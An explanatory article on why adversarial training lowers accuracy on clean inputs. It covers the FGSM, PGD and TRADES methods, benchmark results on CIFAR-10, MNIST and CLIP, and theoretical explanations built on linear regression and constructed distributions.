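# Why adversarial training can raise error on ordinary inputs: the robustness–accuracy tradeoff and its explanation in linear regression

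## Adversarial training and the two kinds of error

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs altered to fool it. Each training step replaces an example with the altered version that the model currently handles worst, and keeps the correct answer. This makes models much harder to fool, but often less accurate on unaltered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an image classifier this way and got 87.3% of ordinary test photographs right, compared with 95.2% with normal training. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the robustness–accuracy tradeoff and have offered several quite different explanations for it.

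### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) created the best-known one by adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to a caption in the radiology survey *Convolutional neural networks*. The two images look the same to a person. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

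The noise looks random, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it from the gradient of the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to every number in the image. They shifted each number by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raised the loss, and named this the fast gradient sign method. A linear model shows why it works so well. If the output is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n. The effects of random shifts would mostly cancel out. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers, so changes far too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

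Any model fails if the attacker may replace the whole image, so we first specify which changes the attacker may make. The perturbation set of an input x, written T(x), contains every altered version of x that the attacker may choose.

Image research usually uses the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of images in which no single number differs from the original by more than ε. A common radius is 8/255. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this radius lets an attacker change all of them at once by up to 8 levels each, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to at most ε. The attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels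 and so 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255, the most that the ℓ∞ ball allows, produces an image at ℓ2 distance 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

Neither ball contains every image that looks the same to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, often by a lot, but the picture still shows the same thing. For this reason, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used a perturbation set of rotations up to 30° combined with shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's size. They tested 775 versions of every picture, using a grid of 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, and counted the model as correct only if it classified every version correctly. By that measure, the accuracy of a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93% to 3%. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that small, realistic shifts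 still cause errors in modern networks.

### Standard error and robust error

There are now two different things to measure. Write f_θ for the model with parameters θ, ℓ for the loss, and E for the average over inputs x and correct outputs y drawn from the population. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, define

L_std(θ) = E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

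L_rob(θ) = E[ max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The first is the standard error, the expected loss on unaltered inputs. The second is the robust error, the expected loss when an attacker replaces each input with the worst member of its perturbation set. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then subtracting each from 1 gives the standard accuracy and the robust accuracy. (Statisticians use "standard error" for something unrelated, the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples. That meaning plays no part here.)

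If T(x) contains x itself, robust error is always at least as high as standard error. For every input, the maximum loss over T(x) is at least the loss at x, so the same is true of their averages over the population. The gap between the two errors can be arbitrarily large.

Robust error is defined by the worst case, so an average over random perturbations is a much weaker test. Any measured robust error is also an underestimate unless someone has searched the whole of T(x). For example, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier was 50.0% against a 7-step attack but 45.8% against a 20-step attack on the same network, because the longer attack searched better.

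### Training against the worst case

Normal training looks for parameters with low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters with low robust loss, which makes it two optimization problems, one inside the other:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner maximization finds the altered input that most increases the current model's loss, as an attacker would. The trainer then handles the outer minimization, choosing parameters that keep the loss low even on this input. In practice, an average over the training set replaces the expectation E.

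Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies the fast gradient sign method in several small steps instead of one large one. With their CIFAR-10 settings, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8 (on the 0–255 scale) around the photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the image.
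3. Move each number by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball: wherever a number has ended up more than 8 levels from its original value, reset it to the nearest permitted one.
5. Go back to step 2, until there have been seven rounds.
6. Take one ordinary training step on the altered photographs, with the labels of the originals.

The model has changed after step 6, so the attack starts from scratch the next time the same photograph comes up. The whole procedure takes about eight gradient computations where normal training needs one.

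Step 6 treats the altered photographs as fixed even though they depend on the parameters, so it isn't obvious that it makes progress on the outer problem. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this for a smooth loss by showing that the gradient at the exact worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues also relied on experiments. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The adversarial loss also fell steadily during training.

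For rotations, however, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps often miss the worst case, because the loss has many spurious peaks as the angle and shift vary. So they drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on whichever gave the highest loss, a procedure they call worst-of-10.

### Why the loss of accuracy is puzzling

It would be no surprise if training on wrong labels did harm. Turn a handwritten 6 upside down, keep the label "6", and the model will learn something false. But researchers choose perturbation sets precisely to avoid this. Raghunathan and colleagues call a perturbation consistent if it leaves the distribution of the correct output unchanged:

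P(y | x′) = P(y | x) for every x′ in T(x)

An image of a truck still shows a truck after it is rotated by ten degrees or altered by invisible noise. Training on such images with correct labels adds only true information.

True information should improve prediction. If the true function is among the predictors that fit the training data, each additional example consistent with it rules out some wrong predictors and never the true one. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, compares this to assuming that most coefficients in a regression are zero, which improves prediction when the assumption holds. Early evidence also supported this expectation. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error on clean test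 digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

But this argument is incomplete. A learning method returns only one predictor from the set that fits the data, and narrowing that set doesn't guarantee a better choice. The outcome depends on the method's inductive bias, the rule by which it selects a predictor. Linear regression is the simplest setting for studying that rule.

### Linear regression with more parameters than data

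In linear regression, the input x is a list of d numbers, and the model predicts the weighted sum xᵀθ. We assume the correct output is also linear in x and has no noise, so y = xᵀθ* for some parameter vector θ*. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and y. Adding a perturbation δ to the input is consistent, meaning that it leaves the correct output unchanged, exactly when δᵀθ* = 0.

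The standard error takes a convenient form. The prediction misses by xᵀ(θ − θ*), and squaring and averaging gives

L_std(θ) = E[ (xᵀ(θ − θ*))² ] = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*), where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

The population covariance matrix Σ determines how much a parameter error in each direction adds to the standard error. If Σ is diagonal with entries λ₁, λ₂, …, the standard error is λ₁ times the squared error in the first parameter, plus λ₂ times the squared error in the second, and so on. An error in a parameter therefore adds a lot to the standard error when the corresponding input is usually large, and almost nothing when that input rarely differs from zero.

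The n training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and their outputs form a vector y. The null space of X is the set of vectors u for which Xu = 0. Adding such a u to θ changes no prediction on the training data, so the data carry no information about the component of θ in the null space. When d exceeds n, the null space contains more than the zero vector, and infinitely many parameter vectors fit the data perfectly. Such a model is called overparameterized, and a parameter vector that fits the data perfectly is called an interpolant.

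Which one does a learning method return? The usual object of study is the minimum-norm interpolant, the shortest vector that fits:

θ̂ = the θ with the smallest ‖θ‖₂ such that Xθ = y

The minimum-norm solution has no component in the null space, because removing one would give a shorter vector that fits the data equally well. So it equals θ* in the directions that the data determine and is zero in the others.

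This interpolant matters mainly because ordinary gradient descent also finds it when θ starts at zero. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to θ, so θ never acquires a null-space component. But Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that Adam, a widely used optimizer, in some regimes selects a different interpolant, the one whose largest entry is as small as possible.

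A linear model can approximate a neural network in some settings. As Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, a network can have so many parameters that training barely moves them from their starting values. Its output is then close to linear in the parameters, though still not in the input. Not every network trains this way, so results about linear regression are at best suggestive for the others. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits the training data exactly, can predict almost optimally even when the data are noisy, provided that the directions unimportant for prediction far outnumber the training examples.

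Suppose there are two parameters, with true values θ* = (3, 1), and a single training input (1, 2), so that the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Every θ on the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fits this observation, and moving along the null space, in the direction (2, −1), doesn't change the fit. The shortest vector on the line is (1, 2), regardless of λ₁ and λ₂. It differs from θ* by −2 in the first parameter and +1 in the second, so its standard error is 4λ₁ + λ₂. This is 5 if both inputs have unit weight, 13 if λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, and 37 if λ₁ = 9 and λ₂ = 1.

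Perturbing the training input to (1.1, 1.7) leaves the correct output at 3.3 + 1.7 = 5, so the perturbation is consistent. But the estimate (1, 2), which is exact on the original training input, predicts 4.5 here. Raghunathan and colleagues call the minimum-norm interpolant of the original data alone the standard estimator. The augmented estimator is the minimum-norm interpolant of the original data together with correctly labelled extra points. In this example, one extra point, (1.1, 1.7) with output 5, determines both parameters, so the augmented estimator is (3, 1) and has no error of either kind. When the original data leave only one direction undetermined, a correct extra example can only help. For their simplest case in which it hurts, Raghunathan and colleagues used three parameters and one observation.

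## 2017 to 2019: The first measurements of lost accuracy

Researchers measured the loss of accuracy before anyone had a theory to explain it. Most of the early measurements used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Mądry and colleagues' normally trained network misclassified about 480 of the unperturbed test images, and the network they adversarially trained at radius 8/255 misclassified about 1,270, roughly 2.6 times as many.

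PGD training raised robust accuracy to 45.8%. With normal training, it was 3.5% in Raghunathan and colleagues' 2019 paper and 0.8% in their 2020 paper. The 2020 paper also covers TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes a network for changing its prediction when the image changes slightly. TRADES reached a standard accuracy of 84.0% and a robust accuracy of 55.4%. Its robust accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher than that of PGD training, and its standard accuracy was 3.3 points lower. The standard accuracy lost to robust training at a given radius therefore depends on the training method.

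Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report that both networks classify 100% of the training images correctly, and that the adversarially trained one still does so when those images are perturbed by PGD. A network of this size can therefore be both accurate and robust on 50,000 training images. The errors appear only on new images, so the adversarially trained network loses accuracy because it generalizes less well, not because it fails to fit its training data.

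Smaller networks can fail during training itself. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. When they trained the small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image, although normal training could make them accurate. The type of attack also mattered. Networks trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method at a large radius learned to handle only the narrow set of images that method produces. They did badly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD.

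### Larger radii cost more

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the loss of accuracy at several radii. To check whether it arises only because adversarial training never uses unaltered images, they also trained a second set of networks on batches that were half ordinary and half adversarial. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 92.20%. The table gives the results for the adversarially trained networks, with each robust accuracy measured at the training radius.

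| ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy, adversarial images only | Robust accuracy, adversarial images only | Standard accuracy, half ordinary images | Robust accuracy, half ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

The drop in standard accuracy roughly doubles each time the radius doubles, from 2.6 points to 5.7 and then 12.6. Mixing ordinary images into training recovers some of that accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by a similar amount. At a radius of 8/255, standard accuracy rises by 5.2 points and robust accuracy falls by 4.4. Standard accuracy also falls as the radius of an ℓ2 ball grows, from 91.77% at 20/255 to 88.38% at 80/255 and 75.75% at 320/255.

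At 8/255 this network lost 12.6 points, while Mądry and colleagues' lost 7.9. The difference is most likely due to size, since the two networks have a similar design but most layers of the Mądry network have ten times as many filters. The smaller network may therefore have lost some of the 12.6 points because it was too small to fit the altered images, rather than because it generalized poorly.

Raghunathan and colleagues encountered the same limit in 2020. With WRN-40-2, a much narrower network than the one in their main comparison, they could fit adversarial images only at small radii. Its standard accuracy, averaged over two runs, was 94.63% with normal training, 94.15% with adversarial training at 1/255 and 92.69% at 2/255. Its robust accuracies at those radii were 85.59% and 77.87%. They gave ordinary and adversarial images equal weight, so their results are most comparable to those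 from the half-and-half networks of Tsipras and colleagues. The losses in standard accuracy at 2/255 are nearly the same, 1.9 points for Raghunathan and 2.1 for Tsipras. The half-point loss at 1/255 is less certain because, with 10,000 test images, chance differences in which images are included shift an accuracy near 95% by about 0.2 points either way.

### Rotations and translations

With some perturbation sets, adversarial training does not lower standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained WRN-40-2 to withstand rotations and shifts, using the perturbation set and worst-of-10 procedure of Engstrom and colleagues. Standard accuracy was 94.6% with normal training and 95.0% with worst-of-10. Robust accuracy, measured over the full grid of angles and shifts, rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Training on a single random transformation of each image gave 95.1% standard and 67.7% robust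 accuracy.

A difference of 0.4 points is too small to count as a real gain, but there is clearly no loss like the one at 8/255. The result may not hold for every network, since Engstrom and colleagues' own smaller network reached about 93% with normal training and 91.3% with worst-of-10.

This exception is still important because a rotation alters the pixels far more than invisible noise does. If requiring the same answer across a set of perturbations always lowered accuracy, training with rotations should have lowered it a lot. Any explanation of the loss therefore has to depend on which perturbations the trainer chooses and how they relate to the data.

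### The dispute over MNIST

MNIST was the subject of a direct disagreement. Researchers usually set the ℓ∞ radius there at 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, but handwritten digits are simple shapes and stay legible. (There is a ceiling: as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.)

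Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training at radius 0.3 lowered accuracy slightly, from 99.2% to 98.8%. Tsipras and colleagues found a larger loss at the same radius. Their normally trained network classified 99.31% of the test digits correctly, while adversarial training gave 99.36% at radius 0.1, 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3. The network trained at radius 0.3 therefore made nearly four times as many errors as the normally trained one.

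Raghunathan and colleagues disputed this in 2019. They argued that the adversarially trained network's starting weights had kept it from finishing learning, even after many passes through the data. They switched to Xavier initialization, a standard method that scales the random starting weights to the size of each layer so that signals don't become too small or too large as they pass through the network. Adversarial training then converged faster, and the loss of ordinary accuracy disappeared at the same level of robust accuracy. Their small three-layer network reached 91% robust accuracy at radius 0.3, and its error on ordinary digits was no higher than with normal training. The starting weights made no difference to normal training, which may be why the problem was easy to miss.

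The results of Tsipras and colleagues for training on half ordinary and half adversarial images support this diagnosis. At radius 0.3, the network trained on both kinds of image had a standard accuracy of 99.17% and a robust accuracy of 89.51%, while the one trained only on adversarial images had 97.37% and 89.92%. A network could therefore be almost as robust as the second one and hardly less accurate than a normally trained one, but training on adversarial images alone did not produce it.

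The large network's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be the same kind of accident, because the network had fitted every training image, altered and unaltered, and still did worse on new ones. The cause is less clear for small CIFAR-10 networks.

### How far to trust the robust accuracies

Measuring standard accuracy requires no attacker, so the losses above don't depend on how strong an attack is, but the gains in robust accuracy do. Nearly all the early robust accuracy figures come from PGD, and a better search for adversarial examples can only lower them. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network scored 93.2% against one run of 40 PGD steps, 90.4% against the best of 20 such runs, and 89.3% when each of the 20 runs had 100 steps. The attack settings can be unclear even within one paper. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the attack behind their 2020 CIFAR-10 comparison as 20 steps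 in one place and as 40 steps with five restarts in another.

Mądry and colleagues justified relying on PGD by conjecturing that no attack using only gradients would do much better, since their restarts had all ended at about the same loss. They compared this to cryptography, where a code only has to withstand attackers with feasible computing power. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which used a different loss function, fitted the conjecture. It left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 46.8% accuracy, slightly more than 20-step PGD did.

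But the conjecture covers only gradient attacks, and only when someone runs them well. A defence can make a network's gradients useless without making the network robust, and then PGD fails while other attacks succeed. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack to deal with this. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- a similar attack on a rescaled loss, DLR, which still gives useful gradients when the network is very confident;
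- FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the predicted label changes;
- Square, which uses no gradients and only observes the network's outputs.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The attacks need no tuning, so poorly chosen settings are less likely to make a defence look stronger than it is, and results from different papers are easier to compare. AutoAttack became a common test for new defences. It does not affect the measured loss of standard accuracy, but a PGD figure such as 45.8% or 55.4% is best read as an upper limit on the robustness gained in exchange for that loss.

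### ImageNet and vision-language models

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so the loss seen on them may not occur with larger images or newer models. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so Tsipras and colleagues used a reduced version. Restricted ImageNet merges some of the classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. With the full training set, standard accuracy again fell as the radius grew.

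More recent work usually adjusts a model already trained on a huge collection of images. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", and can do so even for datasets it has never trained on. They tested three existing methods of adversarial fine-tuning, TeCoA, TGA and FARE, which continue CLIP's training on adversarial versions of the ImageNet photographs. They also tested their own method, R-Adapt+. The table shows the accuracies they reported, averaged over 16 datasets, with attacks at radius 4/255.

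| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, APGD-CE | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unmodified | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| TGA | 56.3% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% | 53.5% |

The three fine-tuning methods lowered average accuracy by 13 to 20 points, more than PGD training did on CIFAR-10 at twice the radius. This average combines two kinds of damage. To separate them, Nie and colleagues replaced the parts of the original CLIP one after another with the corresponding parts of the FARE model. On ImageNet, replacing the early layers raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy, which is the familiar tradeoff. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs not used in the fine-tuning, both accuracies fell as more layers were replaced. The deeper layers had adapted to ImageNet at the expense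 of other datasets, without improving robustness.

R-Adapt+ supports the same conclusion. It does not change any of CLIP's weights. Instead, it blurs the image slightly and mixes a fixed pattern, learned from 2,000 images, into the output of the first attention layer. Standard accuracy falls by only 2.8 points. R-Adapt+ and FARE are about equally robust against PGD, so most of FARE's 13.6-point loss was not necessary to reach that level of robustness.

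The robust accuracies are less certain than the standard ones. Nie and colleagues' main results are labeled AutoAttack, but the averages are identical to those for APGD-CE alone. Against R-Adapt+, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack by 3.7 points, and under it the method no longer leads FARE. An attack at 4/255 also lowers TeCoA's accuracy by only about a point, which is odd given that attacks at 8/255 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by more than 40 points. More thorough attacks might well lower all these figures.

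### Fine-tuning without an adversary

The tension also appears in ordinary fine-tuning, where robustness changes as a by-product of training for accuracy. In the 2025 conference paper *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned 231 models with seven strategies. They started with a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and used no adversarial training at any stage. They tracked the model's robustness to PGD at the very small radius of 1/255 on five datasets.

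On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, standard accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 training steps under several of the strategies. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, partly because a model can't be robustly right about photographs it gets wrong. It then fell to about 10% as standard accuracy made its last gains.

How much robustness fell as accuracy rose depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the original training data, robustness stayed fairly steady over the last two percentage points of accuracy gained. On Caltech256 and two datasets that require distinguishing bird species or dog breeds, robustness dropped sharply over the last ten points.

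The tradeoff also depended on the fine-tuning strategy. Li and colleagues scored each strategy by the area under the curve of its best combinations of accuracy and robustness, where 1 would be perfect. On CIFAR-10, BitFit, which adjusts only the constant terms in each layer, scored 0.21, compared with 0.11 for retraining every weight and 0.06 for retraining only the final layer. On Caltech256, Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules between frozen layers, scored highest at 0.34, followed by BitFit at 0.33.

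On a sixth dataset, Li and colleagues tested robustness to changes in style instead of attacks. They fine-tuned models on one kind of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, without the steep fall they saw under attack.

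## 2018 to 2019: Explanations that hold even with unlimited data

The earliest theories attributed the loss of accuracy to the classification problem itself. If every classifier that resists attack is less accurate than the most accurate one, more training data cannot remove the conflict. To study this, theorists assume that the learner knows the data distribution exactly. The most accurate predictor is then the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label. Whether it is also robust depends on the distribution and on which perturbations are allowed.

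### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution for which they could prove that the conflict exists. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent draws from N(ηy, 1)

Here N(ηy, 1) is the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. The first feature is reliable. If p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. Each of the other features is almost useless on its own because η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

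The average of the weak features also has mean ηy, but its variance is only 1/d. In the example, the average is centred on 0.03 or −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the reliable one, x₁, is therefore much more accurate than one that relies on x₁.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here, can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly as if they came from the opposite class. The averaging classifier is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the reliable feature, because that would take a shift of at least 1.

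No cleverer classifier can avoid this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

To see why, we can sort the inputs into four groups by the sign of x₁ and the class whose distribution the weak features follow. In unaltered data, the weak features always follow the distribution of the true class. After the attack, they follow that of the wrong class, so the correct label for each group is reversed. In each group, the classifier's accuracy under attack therefore equals its error rate on unaltered data.

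The attack also changes how common the groups are. Those in which x₁ and the weak features disagree go from a total probability of 1 − p to p, an increase by a factor of p/(1 − p), and the other two become rarer. Robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error.

With p = 0.95, that factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

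Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed the training of a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on this distribution. If the weak features are slightly stronger (η ≥ 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, normal training gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives standard and robust accuracy of p. Under attack, a weak feature points to the wrong class on average, so any weight on it raises the loss, and adversarial training removes that weight.

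Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label is roughly ε or more. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold, while the normally trained one used even very weakly correlated pixels. They then trained normally on only the best-correlated pixels, and as they gradually added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

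Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. Tsipras and colleagues took this as evidence that more data does not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues, who argued that limited data causes the conflict, reported the opposite trend on CIFAR-10.

### Standard error plus boundary error

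Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced the TRADES method along with a simple decomposition. A classifier can fail on an attacked input in two ways. Either it was already wrong on the unaltered input, or it was right but the attacker could push the input across the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Therefore

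robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but has its decision boundary within distance ε of that input. Zhang and colleagues, who call standard error "natural error", measured robust error on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues' defence had a robust error of 53.0%, made up of 12.7% standard error and 40.3% boundary error. A TRADES network had a robust error of 43.4%, made up of 15.1% standard error and 28.3% boundary error.

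The decomposition holds for every classifier, so it doesn't show that the two terms conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave an example where they do. The input x is a single number, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes, five of each class. The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly and has 0% standard error, but every point is within ε of the opposite class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% standard error and 50% robust error.

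No classifier has a robust error below one half here. Each point x in a negative stripe has a partner, x + ε, in the next, positive stripe. A classifier that is right at x under every attack must also label x + ε negative, which is wrong, so it can be right under every attack on at most one point of each pair.

The TRADES loss has one term for each part of the error:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in T(x) of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

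The first term penalizes wrong predictions on unaltered inputs. The second penalizes any difference between the predictions on x and on its worst altered version, x′, whether or not the prediction on x is right. Raghunathan and colleagues' implementation measures this difference with the KL divergence, which captures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Training searches for x′ with PGD, starting from x plus a little random noise, because at x itself the difference and its gradient are both zero and PGD would have no direction to follow.

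The weight 1/λ sets the balance. In the stripe example, a very small weight gives the Bayes classifier, and a very large one gives the classifier that always outputs "positive". Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight on real images, using a mid-sized network for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031 (about 8/255) and a small one for MNIST at radius 0.1.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 standard accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | MNIST standard accuracy | MNIST robust accuracy |
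|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

As the weight grows, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0.

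These figures are for one training method and don't show the best that any classifier could do. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, which used a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy. They list Mądry and colleagues' defence at 87.3% and 47.0%. TRADES was better on both measures, so at least some of the accuracy lost to PGD training was avoidable.

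### A robust classifier that simple models cannot represent

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumed instead that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because people classify images accurately and are hard to fool with small changes. Nakkiran hypothesized that such a classifier needs more capacity (a wider range of functions that the model can represent) than an accurate but fragile one.

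In Nakkiran's first example, each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The attacker may change each feature by up to 1/2. A linear classifier can predict y from the sign of the features' sum. With n = 40,000, the sum is centred on 800y with a standard deviation of 200, so the prediction is almost always right. The classifier also withstands random noise, but an attacker can reverse the sign by shifting the sum by up to 20,000.

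If the classifier first rounds each feature to the nearer of −1 and +1, it undoes the attack completely, so its robust error equals its tiny standard error. A linear classifier cannot round its inputs, and Nakkiran proved that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above a fixed positive level, however many features there are.

Among linear classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the features with equal weights, Nakkiran also proved a tradeoff:

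robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the attack radius. Using k features, such a classifier has a standard error of at least 0.49ᵏ, since all k may be wrong at once. Its robust accuracy also shrinks exponentially in k, because the chance that the features agree strongly enough to survive the attack becomes tiny. At a radius of 1/2, these bounds give a γ of about 0.16. A standard error of 1% then implies a robust error of at least 52%, and a standard error of one in a million implies at least 89%.

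Rounding is simple, so Nakkiran constructed a second example in which robustness requires far more computation. The input contains a random string of bits z and one extra number, ε·g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute. The label is g(z). A normal classifier can read the answer from the extra number. An attacker can erase that number with a change of size ε, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from z.

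Capacity clearly limits small image networks, some of which cannot fit the adversarially altered training images. For large networks, Nakkiran's explanation remains possible but has little direct evidence. Raghunathan and colleagues objected that adversarially trained networks classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly even under attack, so they don't seem to lack capacity. But fitting 50,000 images is easier than representing a rule that works on new ones. In Nakkiran's second example, a large enough table could store the correct answer for every training input without being able to compute g for any other input.

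### Whether the perturbations change the best prediction

Raghunathan and colleagues had a different objection to the examples of Tsipras and Zhang. In both, the perturbations change the output of the Bayes classifier, so they are not consistent. In the stripe example, moving by ε changes the correct label. In the example with weak features, the attack reverses the evidence. When the weak features average 0.03, they favour the label +1 by odds of about 66 million to one. After the attack they favour −1 by the same odds, and the reliable feature, worth only 19 to one, is too weak to offset them.

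If what a person can see in a photograph always determines its correct label, then imperceptible noise cannot change that label. A classifier that always gave the correct label would therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to such noise.

Tsipras and colleagues have two replies. One is that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people don't notice. A classifier limited to features people can see might then be less accurate than the best classifier that uses fragile ones. This argument is plausible for images that people find ambiguous, such as small or blurry photographs, but it doesn't apply to images that people label easily.

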